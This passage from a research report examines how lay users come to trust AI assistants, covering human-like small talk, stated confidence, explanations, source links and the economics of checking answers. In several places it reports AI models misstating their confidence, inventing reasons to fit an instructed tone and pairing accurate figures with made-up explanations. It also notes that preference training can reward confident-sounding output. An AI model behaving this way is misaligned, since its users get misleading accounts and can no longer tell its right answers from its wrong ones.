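These are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if a developer made an assistant seem more emotional. But they suggest that making it seem to have feelings is not an effective way to get people to follow its advice. Small talk might still increase reliance by making an assistant seem clever, as when it remembers a detail from earlier in the conversation. Liao and Sundar's experiment combined Aida's memory with its greetings, so the results can't show which of them mattered.

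Reani and colleagues found that the financial adviser's human-likeness was more closely related to affective than to cognitive trust. If people act mainly on their view of an adviser's competence, a design that makes them feel warmly towards it may change what they say about it more than how they act. The experiment measured only ratings, not whether anyone would have invested.

### What knowing about finance changes

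Reani and colleagues also examined whether people who knew more about finance reacted differently. They asked participants how risky it would be to follow the adviser's recommendation and estimated how much this rating changed with each extra point of human-likeness.

For people who knew little about finance, each point lowered the rating by about 0.09 by way of cognitive trust. For people who knew a lot, it lowered it by only 0.06 in this way, and human-likeness was also directly related to a rating 0.16 points higher. So the knowledgeable people who found the adviser more human-like saw slightly more risk overall. Among the others, the two effects roughly cancelled out. (The paper's abstract describes the indirect effect for knowledgeable people as positive, which doesn't match the −0.06 in its regression analysis.)

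I would be cautious about reading this as a sign that human-like design reassures lay users and makes experts wary.

The effects were tiny on a seven-point scale, and the interaction between knowledge and human-likeness was not significant in the main regression. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it highly tended to trust the adviser more. The researchers did not assess whether the recommendation was good, so a lower risk rating was not necessarily a mistake.

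### The replacement claim

The claim that conversation has replaced the expectation of perfection can be set out in four steps:

1. Earlier users of automation expected it to be nearly perfect.
2. Users of assistants don't expect this.
3. Human-like cues raise trust in an assistant whether or not its answers are right.
4. So the cues now do the work that the expectation used to do.

The first step is only roughly true, because there is little evidence that earlier users typically expected near perfection. Dzindolet's students expected the detector to perform well but not perfectly, and the Berlin participants trusted machines less than they trusted an experienced colleague.

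The second step is more plausible. Very few of the people surveyed by Ryser and colleagues expressed unrestricted trust in ChatGPT. In another experiment, Greussing and colleagues warned half of 508 participants that a chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality, and the warning had no significant effect on trust. This is also consistent with the second step, since people who already expected mistakes would have learned little from the warning. But 55% of participants failed a question about what the researchers had told them. Excluding those participants gave much the same result, but the warning may still have been too vague to matter.

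Even if both steps are true, nobody has asked comparable users of old and new systems the same questions about how accurate they expect those systems to be. The supposed decline in expectations comes from comparing students who looked for soldiers in a 2002 study with chatbot users two decades later. The two groups did different tasks and answered different questions.

The best evidence for the third step comes from combining two experiments. Conversational cues raised trust in Aida's false claims, and a chat-style presentation raised the credibility of correct information about sunscreen. Because the cues and topics differed, this doesn't show that the same cue has the same effect on right and wrong answers. In Reani's experiment, the largest of the three, the cues had no measurable effect on trust.

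A cue that raises trust regardless of accuracy isn't always harmful. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and small talk raises a user's confidence in every answer by ten percentage points. A user who starts at 70% moves closer to the assistant's actual accuracy, while one who starts at 90% becomes overconfident. Cues can also affect the range of tasks for which people trust an assistant. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, more people used the AI for everything when it had a name and a human-like presentation.

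The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three, because assistants have also improved a great deal. Human-like conversation may lead people to trust them, but people may also trust them partly because they are often right.

To have replaced the expectation of perfection, human-like cues would also have to affect trust in the same way, and they probably don't. De Visser's results suggest that trust in a human-like adviser falls more slowly. If conversation had replaced the perfect automation schema, trust should therefore fall less steeply after a mistake than the schema predicts. But the two explanations would look the same for a lay user who never notices a mistake.

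### Three other explanations

Human-like cues may instead add to the expectation of accuracy without replacing it. A person may trust an assistant because they think computers are usually right, and trust it a little more because it is friendly. *Believing Anthropomorphism* gives this some support, because a voice made the information seem more accurate. But none of these experiments varied both the cues and the accuracy people expected, so they can't show whether the cues add to that expectation or replace it.

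Another explanation, from Liao and Sundar, is that the cues remove users' dislike of machines. If so, the cues would not affect users who have no such dislike. This explanation also fits the finding that Aida's friendliness did not make it seem more accurate. But it can't explain why a chat-style presentation also helped a human scientist, so it is unlikely to be the full explanation.

The third alternative is that fluent, informative argument is what mainly persuades people, and the human-like manner only accompanies it. Jones and colleagues found a conversation far more persuasive than a bare hint, but a conversation provides reasons as well as a human-like manner. Research on persuasion helps to separate their effects.

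Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for the theory or against it. It could substantially change people's beliefs in both directions. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. It presumably remained as polite and fluent as before, so the loss probably came from the arguments it could no longer use. (It may also have become more hesitant, which would be a change of manner.)

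The arguments also affected what people thought of the model. People randomly assigned to hear arguments for the conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those assigned to hear arguments against it, and they reported more trust in AI. What an assistant argues for can therefore improve people's impression of it, which is another reason not to assume that a correlation between human-likeness and trust means human-likeness causes trust.

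In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tried to correct false beliefs about fraud in the 2020 US election among 1,802 Republicans. Conversations with an AI that addressed a participant's own claim reduced confidence in that claim more than a control conversation did, so talking to an AI was not enough by itself. Tailoring the argument to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information, which also suggests that a personal touch adds little once the argument is relevant.

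Argument can't fully explain trust either, since Aida's two versions made the same false claims and the friendlier one still gained more trust. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) found that people in the US rated ChatGPT's answers about climate claims as more credible when the answers were richer in meaning and more positive in tone. This was a correlation, and differences between people mattered more than either feature, but it suggests that content and manner can both contribute.

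The four explanations make different predictions about when human-like cues should matter:

| Explanation | Where cues should raise trust | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Mainly among people who don't expect near-perfect accuracy | An equal effect on people who do expect it |
| Addition | Among both groups about equally | A much smaller effect on people who expect near-perfect accuracy |
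| Removed dislike | Only when people think a machine is answering, and mostly if they dislike machines | An equal effect when people think a person is answering |
| Argument | Hardly anywhere, if the reasons stay the same | A clear effect with identical reasons |

By these standards, Liao and Sundar's experiment is evidence that argument is not the only explanation, and the experiment with the scientist is evidence that the removal of dislike is not the only one. Whether human-like conversation has replaced the expectation of perfection is still an open question, because the answer depends on what people expected before the conversation began.

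### An experiment that could separate them

An experiment could settle much of this by independently varying the expectation, the cues, the reasons and the supposed source. Participants with no legal training would fill in a questionnaire about their attitudes to machines, then get a mix of right and wrong answers to questions about tenancy law.

To vary the expectation of perfection honestly, the researchers could first test the assistant on an easy set of 100 questions and a hard set. If it got 98 right on one and 75 on the other, they could tell half the participants about the first result and half about the second. Some participants would see answers with greetings and small talk, and others the same answers without them. Some answers would include reasons, and others only a conclusion. The researchers would also tell some participants that a human adviser had written the answers, and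 explain the deception afterwards.

Participants would state how likely each answer was to be right and whether they would act on it. The researchers could pay them according to the Brier score, so that honest estimates paid best. Because some answers would be wrong, the researchers could test whether the cues changed how well participants told right answers from wrong ones or only how much they trusted the answers on average.

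If human-like conversation has replaced the expectation of perfection, small talk should matter much more to participants who heard about the 75 right answers than to those who heard about the 98. If it has only been added to that expectation, the effect should be similar in both groups. If small talk helps only the supposed machine, and mostly among people who disliked machines beforehand, the better explanation is that it removes their dislike. If the reasons make a large difference and the small talk almost none, the better explanation is that argument persuades participants.

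People who already think an answer is 95% likely to be right can't become much more confident, so small talk would seem to matter less to them even if its effect added to that of expecting perfection. Researchers should therefore compare odds rather than percentage points. A cue that doubles the odds raises one user's confidence from 50% to 67% but another's from 95% to only 97%.

The experiment would also need many participants. Suppose small talk raises trust by a fifth of a standard deviation in one group and not at all in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference from one rating per person, the researchers would need about 3,100 people, more than six times as many as Liao and Sundar had. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number.

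A second stage could test whether the cues affect trust in the same way as the expectation. The researchers would reveal that one of the answers was wrong and then ask how much participants trusted the next few. If the schema account is right, trust should fall most among people who had expected near perfection. If De Visser's result also applies to assistants, trust should fall less among those who had enjoyed the small talk.

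## Stated confidence, explanations and sources as signals

An assistant may state how sure it is, give its reasons or link to sources. A tenant can notice all of these without knowing any tenancy law, and they might help the tenant pick out wrong answers. Small talk can't help with that if the assistant is just as friendly when it is wrong.

A feature of an answer is a useful signal only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones (or the reverse) and the user interprets the difference correctly. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and writes "I'm sure" in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the phrase doubles the odds that an answer is right, from 9:1 to 18:1, or about 95%. Without the phrase the odds fall to 3:1, or 75%, so those are the answers to check first. A user who takes the phrase as a guarantee will accept a wrong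 answer about once in every 19 times it appears.

User C, who sorted answers by their length, relied on a feature that failed the first test.

### The probability in the model and the words on the screen

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token. Researchers can ask a multiple-choice question, read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and treat the highest as the model's internal confidence in its answer. Users normally see only the finished text, and if they ask the assistant how sure it is, the reply is more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from human writing how confident people sound, which is different from learning how often such people are right.

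*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal probability that its answer is right with how likely readers think it is to be right. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. For the short-answer trivia questions among them, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

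They found a calibration gap and a discrimination gap. In calibration, readers' confidence matched the models' accuracy much less closely than the models' internal probabilities did. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The discrimination gap concerns what this report has called resolution. When a right answer and a wrong answer were compared at random, the right one had the higher internal probability about 75% of the time for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 78% for GPT-4o. Readers gave the right one the higher estimate only 59–60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

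The choice of questions probably widened both gaps. The researchers picked questions from across the full range of internal confidence, which left the models only 50% to 63% accurate, so people used to a better assistant would have overrated them. The wide range also made it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones using the internal probability. Still, the readers did only slightly better than guessing, so some gap would probably remain with an ordinary mix of questions.

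In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers told the models how sure to sound and how much to write. Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure of this ability was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 59–60% in the first experiment.

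The models also invented reasons to match the confidence they had been told to express. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" went with low probabilities and "I am sure" with high ones. Both gaps narrowed, so readers can use an honest statement of confidence. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate, because they had learned which of the model's answers were doubtful but had no better answers to give. Across these experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time.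 When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

### Stated confidence in newer models

All three models are now obsolete, and users can easily ask an assistant for a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models on 200 four-option questions. Some questions were about arithmetic or moving objects, some asked for a particular word in a famous book, and a quarter were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

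Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Someone who guessed every answer and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, at 0.367.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibrated confidence, so a good score doesn't by itself show that the stated percentages were informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and stating 82.7% for every question would have given it a score of 0.143 (0.827 × 0.173). Its actual score was better, so its percentages must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Part of this was easy, because the models usually stated about 25% for the unknowable questions. Separating right from wrong answers to 20 similar questions about leases would be harder.

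A model that does well on one test can be badly overconfident on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a quiz on reading charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% confidence on average but was right only 84.3% of the time, while Fable 5 stated 89.3% and was right 97.1% of the time. A user who switched from one to the other would have to interpret "90% sure" differently. Sánchez also reports that in a harder test, which involved searching financial documents, the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

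One leading model overestimated its ability far more in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but its success rate was 10.3%. This procedure favours overestimates, because problems whose difficulty the model underestimated were more likely to be chosen. Few lay users ask about open conjectures, but people select tasks in a similar way when they ask an assistant what it can do and then give it whatever it says it can manage.

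Small models, which people can run on their own computers, are worse still. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested several on hard multiple-choice questions with ten options. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their internal probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside the models it studied, but the confidence those models stated was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the models so that their stated confidence followed this information improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

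### How people read "I'm not sure"

Readers may take an assistant's words in a way it didn't intend, even if it chooses them carefully. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. They relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those beginning "I am certain it's". The figure was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", though few writers would intend much difference between the two. It was 68% for a plain "I would answer it's", so people relied on answers less when they began with "I'm pretty sure it's" than when they didn't state a level of confidence.

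Users can easily reject too many of the answers an assistant is unsure about. If those answers are right 60% of the time, a parent who rejects nearly all of them rejects more right answers than wrong ones. That is sensible if the parent calls a pharmacist instead, but probably not if the parent replaces the answer with a guess.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedging on medical questions with 404 people and a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person expressions like "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted the system less and agreed with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate. The gain in accuracy is the important result, because a general loss of trust could just as well have made people reject good advice.

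In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI that showed a confidence score. Well-calibrated scores raised participants' accuracy by 20%, while miscalibrated scores raised it by only 2%, which could be due to chance. Participants tended to accept confident recommendations even when they were wrong and reject unconfident ones even when they were right. People in both conditions treated higher confidence as a reason to accept a recommendation, so the difference in accuracy came from the scores themselves. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues did not gain accuracy from good scores. One possible reason for the different results is that people can often work out a logic puzzle themselves when the AI seems unsure, but can seldom do so with a professional exam question.

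People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks more exact than a phrase. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users about confidence labels for *When Should I Trust This?* Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and some as how much of the answer came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

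The researchers then showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong answer about the drug, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of wrong ones at 3.63. Confidence labels made about the same difference, with answers marked high confidence rated 3.77 and those marked low confidence 3.62. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of whether the answers were right, so the labels couldn't have helped anyone find the errors. The experiment shows only that people pay a little attention to them. Each person also saw only one answer, and labels may matter more to people who have seen them vary between answers.

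### Tentative advice and disclaimers

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 pieces of chatbot advice about problems such as chest pain, a rash or a child's fever. Five were inaccurate, seven had a disclaimer, and some were worded confidently and others tentatively.

Tentative wording made little difference to how confident the advice sounded to participants. The published ratings average 4.9 out of 7 for confident advice and 5.0 for tentative advice. Accuracy made more difference, with averages of 5.4 for accurate advice and 4.0 for inaccurate advice, so participants may have been partly rating how convincing they found the advice. The tentative wording could also be easy to miss. One tentative reply said that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", where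 a single "probably" is the only hedge in a reassuring sentence.

Participants were much better at spotting bad advice than those in Shekar and colleagues' study, who accepted most of the low-accuracy answers. Depending on the reply, 11% to 36% of participants agreed that an inaccurate reply was accurate, compared with 62% to 87% for accurate replies. But some of the errors were crude. One reply told a person with recurring heartburn to ignore it because heartburn was never dangerous. The researchers also judged accuracy themselves, without asking a clinician.

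This study does not clearly show whether a disclaimer makes people seek a second opinion. Depending on the scenario, between 50% and 89% of people who saw a disclaimer said they would, and the range without one was about as wide. Six of the seven disclaimers were on accurate advice, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the disclaimer from that of better advice.

A standard disclaimer at the end of every medical answer, such as advice to see a doctor, can remind patients that chatbots make mistakes, but it can't help them decide which of ten answers to doubt. A specific warning, such as "Call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm", can help because it gives them something to watch for.

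### Reasons and contradictions

Explanations seem like a better signal, since a wrong answer should be harder to defend. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people. Each answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which got four right. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The last column averages participants' accuracy on the questions Theta got right and their accuracy on those it got wrong.

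| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made participants accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is a modest improvement in resolution. Somebody who accepted everything Theta wrote would have been right 50% of the time, and participants with sources did only slightly better. The questions were unusually hard because the researchers had picked ones that most people in a pilot got wrong. This is also why participants given neither explanations nor sources accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

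Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of the 12 for right answers did. For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

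This signal suits lay users because noticing that half is less than two thirds takes no knowledge of Brazil. But most participants accepted the answer anyway, and most wrong explanations contained no contradiction. If the proportions in this small sample held generally, finding no contradiction should raise a user's confidence only from 90% to about 92%. The three contradictory explanations also belonged to three particular questions, so people may have doubted those answers for other reasons. Contradictions may be harder to notice in a long answer about a lease, where the two conflicting sentences might be a page apart and use different legal terms.

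### Present, opened and supporting

Users can't tell from a link alone whether an answer is right. They have to open the source and check that it supports the claim. Yet the mere presence of a link can be persuasive. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said that links made it seem as if the chatbot had done research. Some of Theta's users also found answers more credible with sources, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had none.

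In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened the sources provided by the AI assistant, Theta. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. They also spent about twice as long on the question. Because participants chose whether to open sources, those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful from the start.

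Few of the rejections came from reading the sources. Participants rejected about 170 of the 616 wrong answers that had sources attached, and they had opened a source in only 57 of those cases. Even among people who had opened an accurate, relevant source, 63% accepted Theta's wrong answer.

In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) found the same reluctance to open sources in a smaller study about coffee and heart health. One of the chatbot's three replies contained an error, and the linked pages had the correct information. Of 57 participants, 38 opened no link, even though right answers earned a small bonus. A friendly manner didn't lead people to open more of the links or answer more accurately than a scientific one. It did lead them to load the source pages more times, but four people loaded them more than 20 times each,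 so I wouldn't rely much on that result.

Participants who read correct information could still answer incorrectly. One read the chatbot's accurate list of symptoms, which included headache and fatigue, reasoned that these could cause dizziness, and gave a wrong answer.

Then there is the question of whether the source supports the claim. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, cite research in which about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations did not support its answer. Kim and colleagues mention an evaluation of AI search engines that often found inaccurate citations and unsupported statements, and a medical case study in which ChatGPT made up sources. These findings are about older systems, and a newer assistant that searches the web is less likely to invent a page. But it can still misread a real one. When Sánchez gave six recent models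 only the documents that contained the answer, they were wrong on 11% to 17% of questions. When he added irrelevant documents, this rose to between 20% and 33%. (The figures depend somewhat on how strictly one grades the answers.)

Sánchez also describes a case in which Fable 5 combined accurate figures with invented explanations. Checking a few of the figures would have reassured a reader without revealing that the explanations were invented. He therefore recommends linking each claim to the specific evidence for it, which he calls a "receipt". Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted something similar, but preferred a quoted excerpt to a bare link because it was easier to check.

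A hedge may also encourage people to open a source. In a pilot by Sohn and colleagues, participants checked the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. After checking, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. Only six people took part, so the pilot justifies a proper experiment but not a firm conclusion.

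### Signals that users reward

Relying on any of these features is risky because developers have a reason to make the features users prefer more common, whether or not the answers get better. Developers often train models on human preferences by having people compare two answers and making the model more likely to write like the one they chose. If people can't tell which answer is right, they will reward whatever makes an answer look right. Kim and colleagues think this is probably why assistants explain themselves at such length.

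Their own results show that such ratings can depend very little on accuracy. Without sources, participants rated the justification for Theta's right answers 5.52 out of 7 and for its wrong answers 5.51. Fregosi and colleagues found that people considered the AI more useful when it expressed high confidence and when its confidence was well calibrated, but a lay user who never learns which answers were right can't judge how well calibrated it is.

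Training of this kind can make a useful signal less informative. In the example at the start of this section, "I'm sure" appeared in 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and raised the chance that an answer was right from 90% to 95%. Suppose users like the phrase, and a new version of the assistant uses it in 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. The phrase now raises the chance only to about 90.5%. Users who learned its meaning from the old version will be overconfident, and those who get no feedback can't find out.

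The objection is weaker when the reward depends on the truth. A developer can train a model on questions with known answers and penalise its stated confidence using the Brier score. If the model's chance of being right is *p* and it states *q*, its expected penalty is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A model that is right 60% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it states 60% and about 0.36 if it states 95%, so sounding surer than it should doesn't pay. But this works only where the developer has the answers. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites evidence that models judge their own accuracy less well on questions unlike those they know. A model that learned honest percentages from exam questions may therefore still be overconfident about a lease, and the tenant can't see how the developer trained it.

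Training can also produce convincing links and quotations, but users can check a quotation against its source, which they can't do with a confident tone. If the assistant quotes a clause from the tenancy contract, the tenant can look for it in their own copy.

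## When to check an answer and when to defer to it

Looking up a quoted clause takes a minute and seldom goes wrong. Most checks take longer and are less reliable, and a user who checks badly may throw out a good answer. This suggests an argument for not checking at all:

1. The assistant is right more often than I am in this field.
2. If I judge its answers for myself, I will overturn right ones as well as wrong ones.
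3. So I will do better if I accept every answer.

Philosophers have debated much the same argument about human experts.

### Replacing one's own reasons

According to Linda Zagzebski, an authority gives us a preemptive reason for belief, meaning one that replaces our other reasons. As Lackey (2018) explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, the other reasons don't vanish, but we stop weighing them against the authority's word. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't also weigh the risk of a fine. Zagzebski thinks deferring is justified if we conscientiously judge that we are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working things out ourselves.

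The main argument for deferring completely comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose I know that an authority is right more often than I am, but I only give its opinion some extra weight. I then make mistakes as rarely as it does when I end up agreeing with it, but as often as I always did when I overrule it. So I can match the authority's record only by deferring completely. Zagzebski adds a comparison of people and rats predicting which of two lights will flash. If the green light flashes 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

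Raz assumes that the person deferring has no other relevant information, but a tenant who has their lease does. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the user alone would get 60. The user overrules the assistant only when its answer contradicts a document in front of them. They do this six times and are right five times, for a total of 94 right answers (90 + 5 − 1). This user knows less than the assistant and overturned a right answer, but would have done worse by always deferring. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the two premises, because it also depends on how many wrong answers the user corrects for each right one they overturn.

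It can also be hard to know whether the assistant is more reliable. Lackey objects that Zagzebski's test would justify the beliefs of white supremacists, because a person raised among them judges the group's teachings using beliefs the group taught them. A user who learned most of what they know about tenancy law from one assistant has a milder form of this problem.

Lackey's other objection is that complete deference leaves people no grounds to reject outrageous claims. If a churchgoer regards her pastor as a moral authority and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men, she would have to set aside all her evidence to the contrary. Similarly, a patient whose assistant recommends taking 50 tablets at once shouldn't ignore what they know about tablets. Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh with the rest. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* argues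 that we should not have a general policy of either adding an authority's reasons to our own or replacing ours with them. Hexsel defends a narrower form of deference that still allows laypeople to disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases, presumably including the 50 tablets.

In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren accepts much of Zagzebski's view and connects it with trust. He argues that to trust somebody is to see a reason not to take precautions against them, so parents who fill the house with cameras don't trust the babysitter. Someone who says "trust me" can't criticise us for failing to weigh the evidence, though someone who only offers evidence can. By this standard, developers who warn users to check important answers are not asking for complete trust.

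Keren also argues that an authority can pass on a good reason to believe something but can't create one. If an assistant has invented a deadline, it has no such reason to give the user, even if its other deadlines were correct.

### What a check is worth

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *d* the share of wrong answers that a check catches, and *f* the share of right answers that it wrongly overturns. Acting on a wrong answer costs the user *L*, overturning a right one costs *M*, and the check itself costs *c*. On average, checking pays if

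(1 − *p*)*dL* − *pfM* − *c* > 0

This assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss, which is optimistic if the user then has to guess.

Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time and a check costs $10 and catches half of its errors. Accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one costs $1,000. Catching errors saves $25 per answer on average (0.05 × 0.5 × $1,000), so the user gains $15 after the cost of the check if it never overturns a right answer. If it overturns 3% of right answers, those mistakes cost $28.50 per answer (0.95 × 0.03 × $1,000), and the user loses $13.50 on average. The user loses money by checking once the check overturns more than about 1.6% of right answers, or one in 63.

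When an assistant is 95% accurate, even a small error rate in checking matters a lot, because there are 19 right answers that could be wrongly overturned for every wrong one that could be corrected. Checking every answer becomes harder to justify as assistants improve. At 99% accuracy, even a check that never overturns a right answer would lose 5 on average.

Checking selectively is much better. User B was 60% confident in 20 answers and 97.5% confident in the other 80. Applying the check with the 3% error rate would gain 172 per answer among the 20 doubtful ones but lose about 27 per answer among the other 80.

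Glancing at an answer for absurdities can also be worthwhile, even though it catches few errors. If the glance takes no effort, catches one error in 20 and never overturns a right answer, the average gain is 2.5 per answer at 95% accuracy. This is another reason not to defer to an assistant that recommends 50 tablets.

### Lay judgment, professional checks and unequal stakes

Lay users' judgment is free, but it may be a poor check. The table assumes an assistant that is right 95% of the time. Its rates for lay users come from Shekar and colleagues' study, in which participants rejected 13% of low-accuracy medical answers and 5% of high-accuracy ones. For comparison, it assumes that a professional would catch 90% of errors, overturn 1% of right answers and charge 50.

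| What mistakes cost | Lay user's own judgment | Professional's check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 either way | −41 | −14.5 |
| 10,000 either way | −410 | +305 |
| The answer is "stay at home": 10,000 if wrong, 200 if wrongly overturned | +55.5 | +398.1 |
| The answer is "go to hospital": 200 if wrong, 10,000 if wrongly overturned | −473.7 | −136 |

When accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, higher stakes make a professional worth paying for and increase the harm from lay users relying on their own judgment. A lay user would do better to accept an answer or ask somebody who knows more, even though it is natural to examine it more closely when a lot depends on it.

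When one mistake would be much worse than the other, it should take less doubt to reject advice that risks the worse one. If the assistant tells a patient to stay at home, even a vague suspicion that it is wrong may be worth acting on, because an unnecessary trip to hospital does much less harm than an untreated emergency. If it tells them to go to hospital, the same suspicion isn't a good reason to stay at home. Patients can follow this rule without being good at judging medical advice, as long as they know which mistake would be worse.

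Deferring to an answer and checking it can both fail if the question was badly put. Suppose 20 questions out of 100 leave out a fact that changes the answer, and the assistant gets 95% of the other 80 right. It will then give wrong answers to 24 users, although it might score 95% on a test with complete questions. Comparing the answers with good sources might reveal two of the four ordinary errors but none of the other 20, because those answers would have been right for the questions as written. A solicitor might catch most of those 20 by asking for the missing facts, such as whether the house was listed or whether the lease had a clause about written changes. So an assistant can be more reliable than a user on exam questions and still give worse advice about that user's own case.

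### What people check

People seem to check answers mostly out of habit. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, and the chatbot answered a mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress. Participants could search the web, question the chatbot or consult another AI, while a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

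Of the 199 people, 82 opened a page other than an AI tool on all six questions, and 63 never did. (In Liao and Sundar's experiment, half of the people offered an optional check used it.) Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to whether people checked, but they opened more ordinary web pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

People who said they trusted chatbots were less likely to consult other sources. Yazan and colleagues take this as evidence that people's existing trust affected whether they checked. But they asked about trust after the task, so some participants may have reported low trust because they had checked and found mistakes.

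The number of ordinary web pages people opened did not predict their accuracy, perhaps because many looked for one page that agreed with the chatbot and stopped there. The questions were also unusually hard to check, because the researchers had chosen ones on which web sources conflicted, and the wrong options were common mistakes from search results.

People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest doing this. But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted other AI tools more than usual, so those who used a second AI may just have been better at this kind of task. The association was clear only when the chatbot's answer was right. Consulting a second AI may have reassured people about right answers, which lowers *f*, without helping them much to catch wrong ones, which would raise *d*.

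Half the participants used a warm chatbot that included emojis and began with "Amazing question!". The warm style roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). The effect on right answers was nearly as large but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057), so warmth seems to have increased agreement in general rather than agreement with wrong answers in particular. Warmth did not measurably reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong, possibly because people who rejected its answer often chose another wrong one.

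Familiarity with AI terms and tools was more useful. It did not predict whether people checked the chatbot's answers, but people with more of it were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

### When a second model agrees

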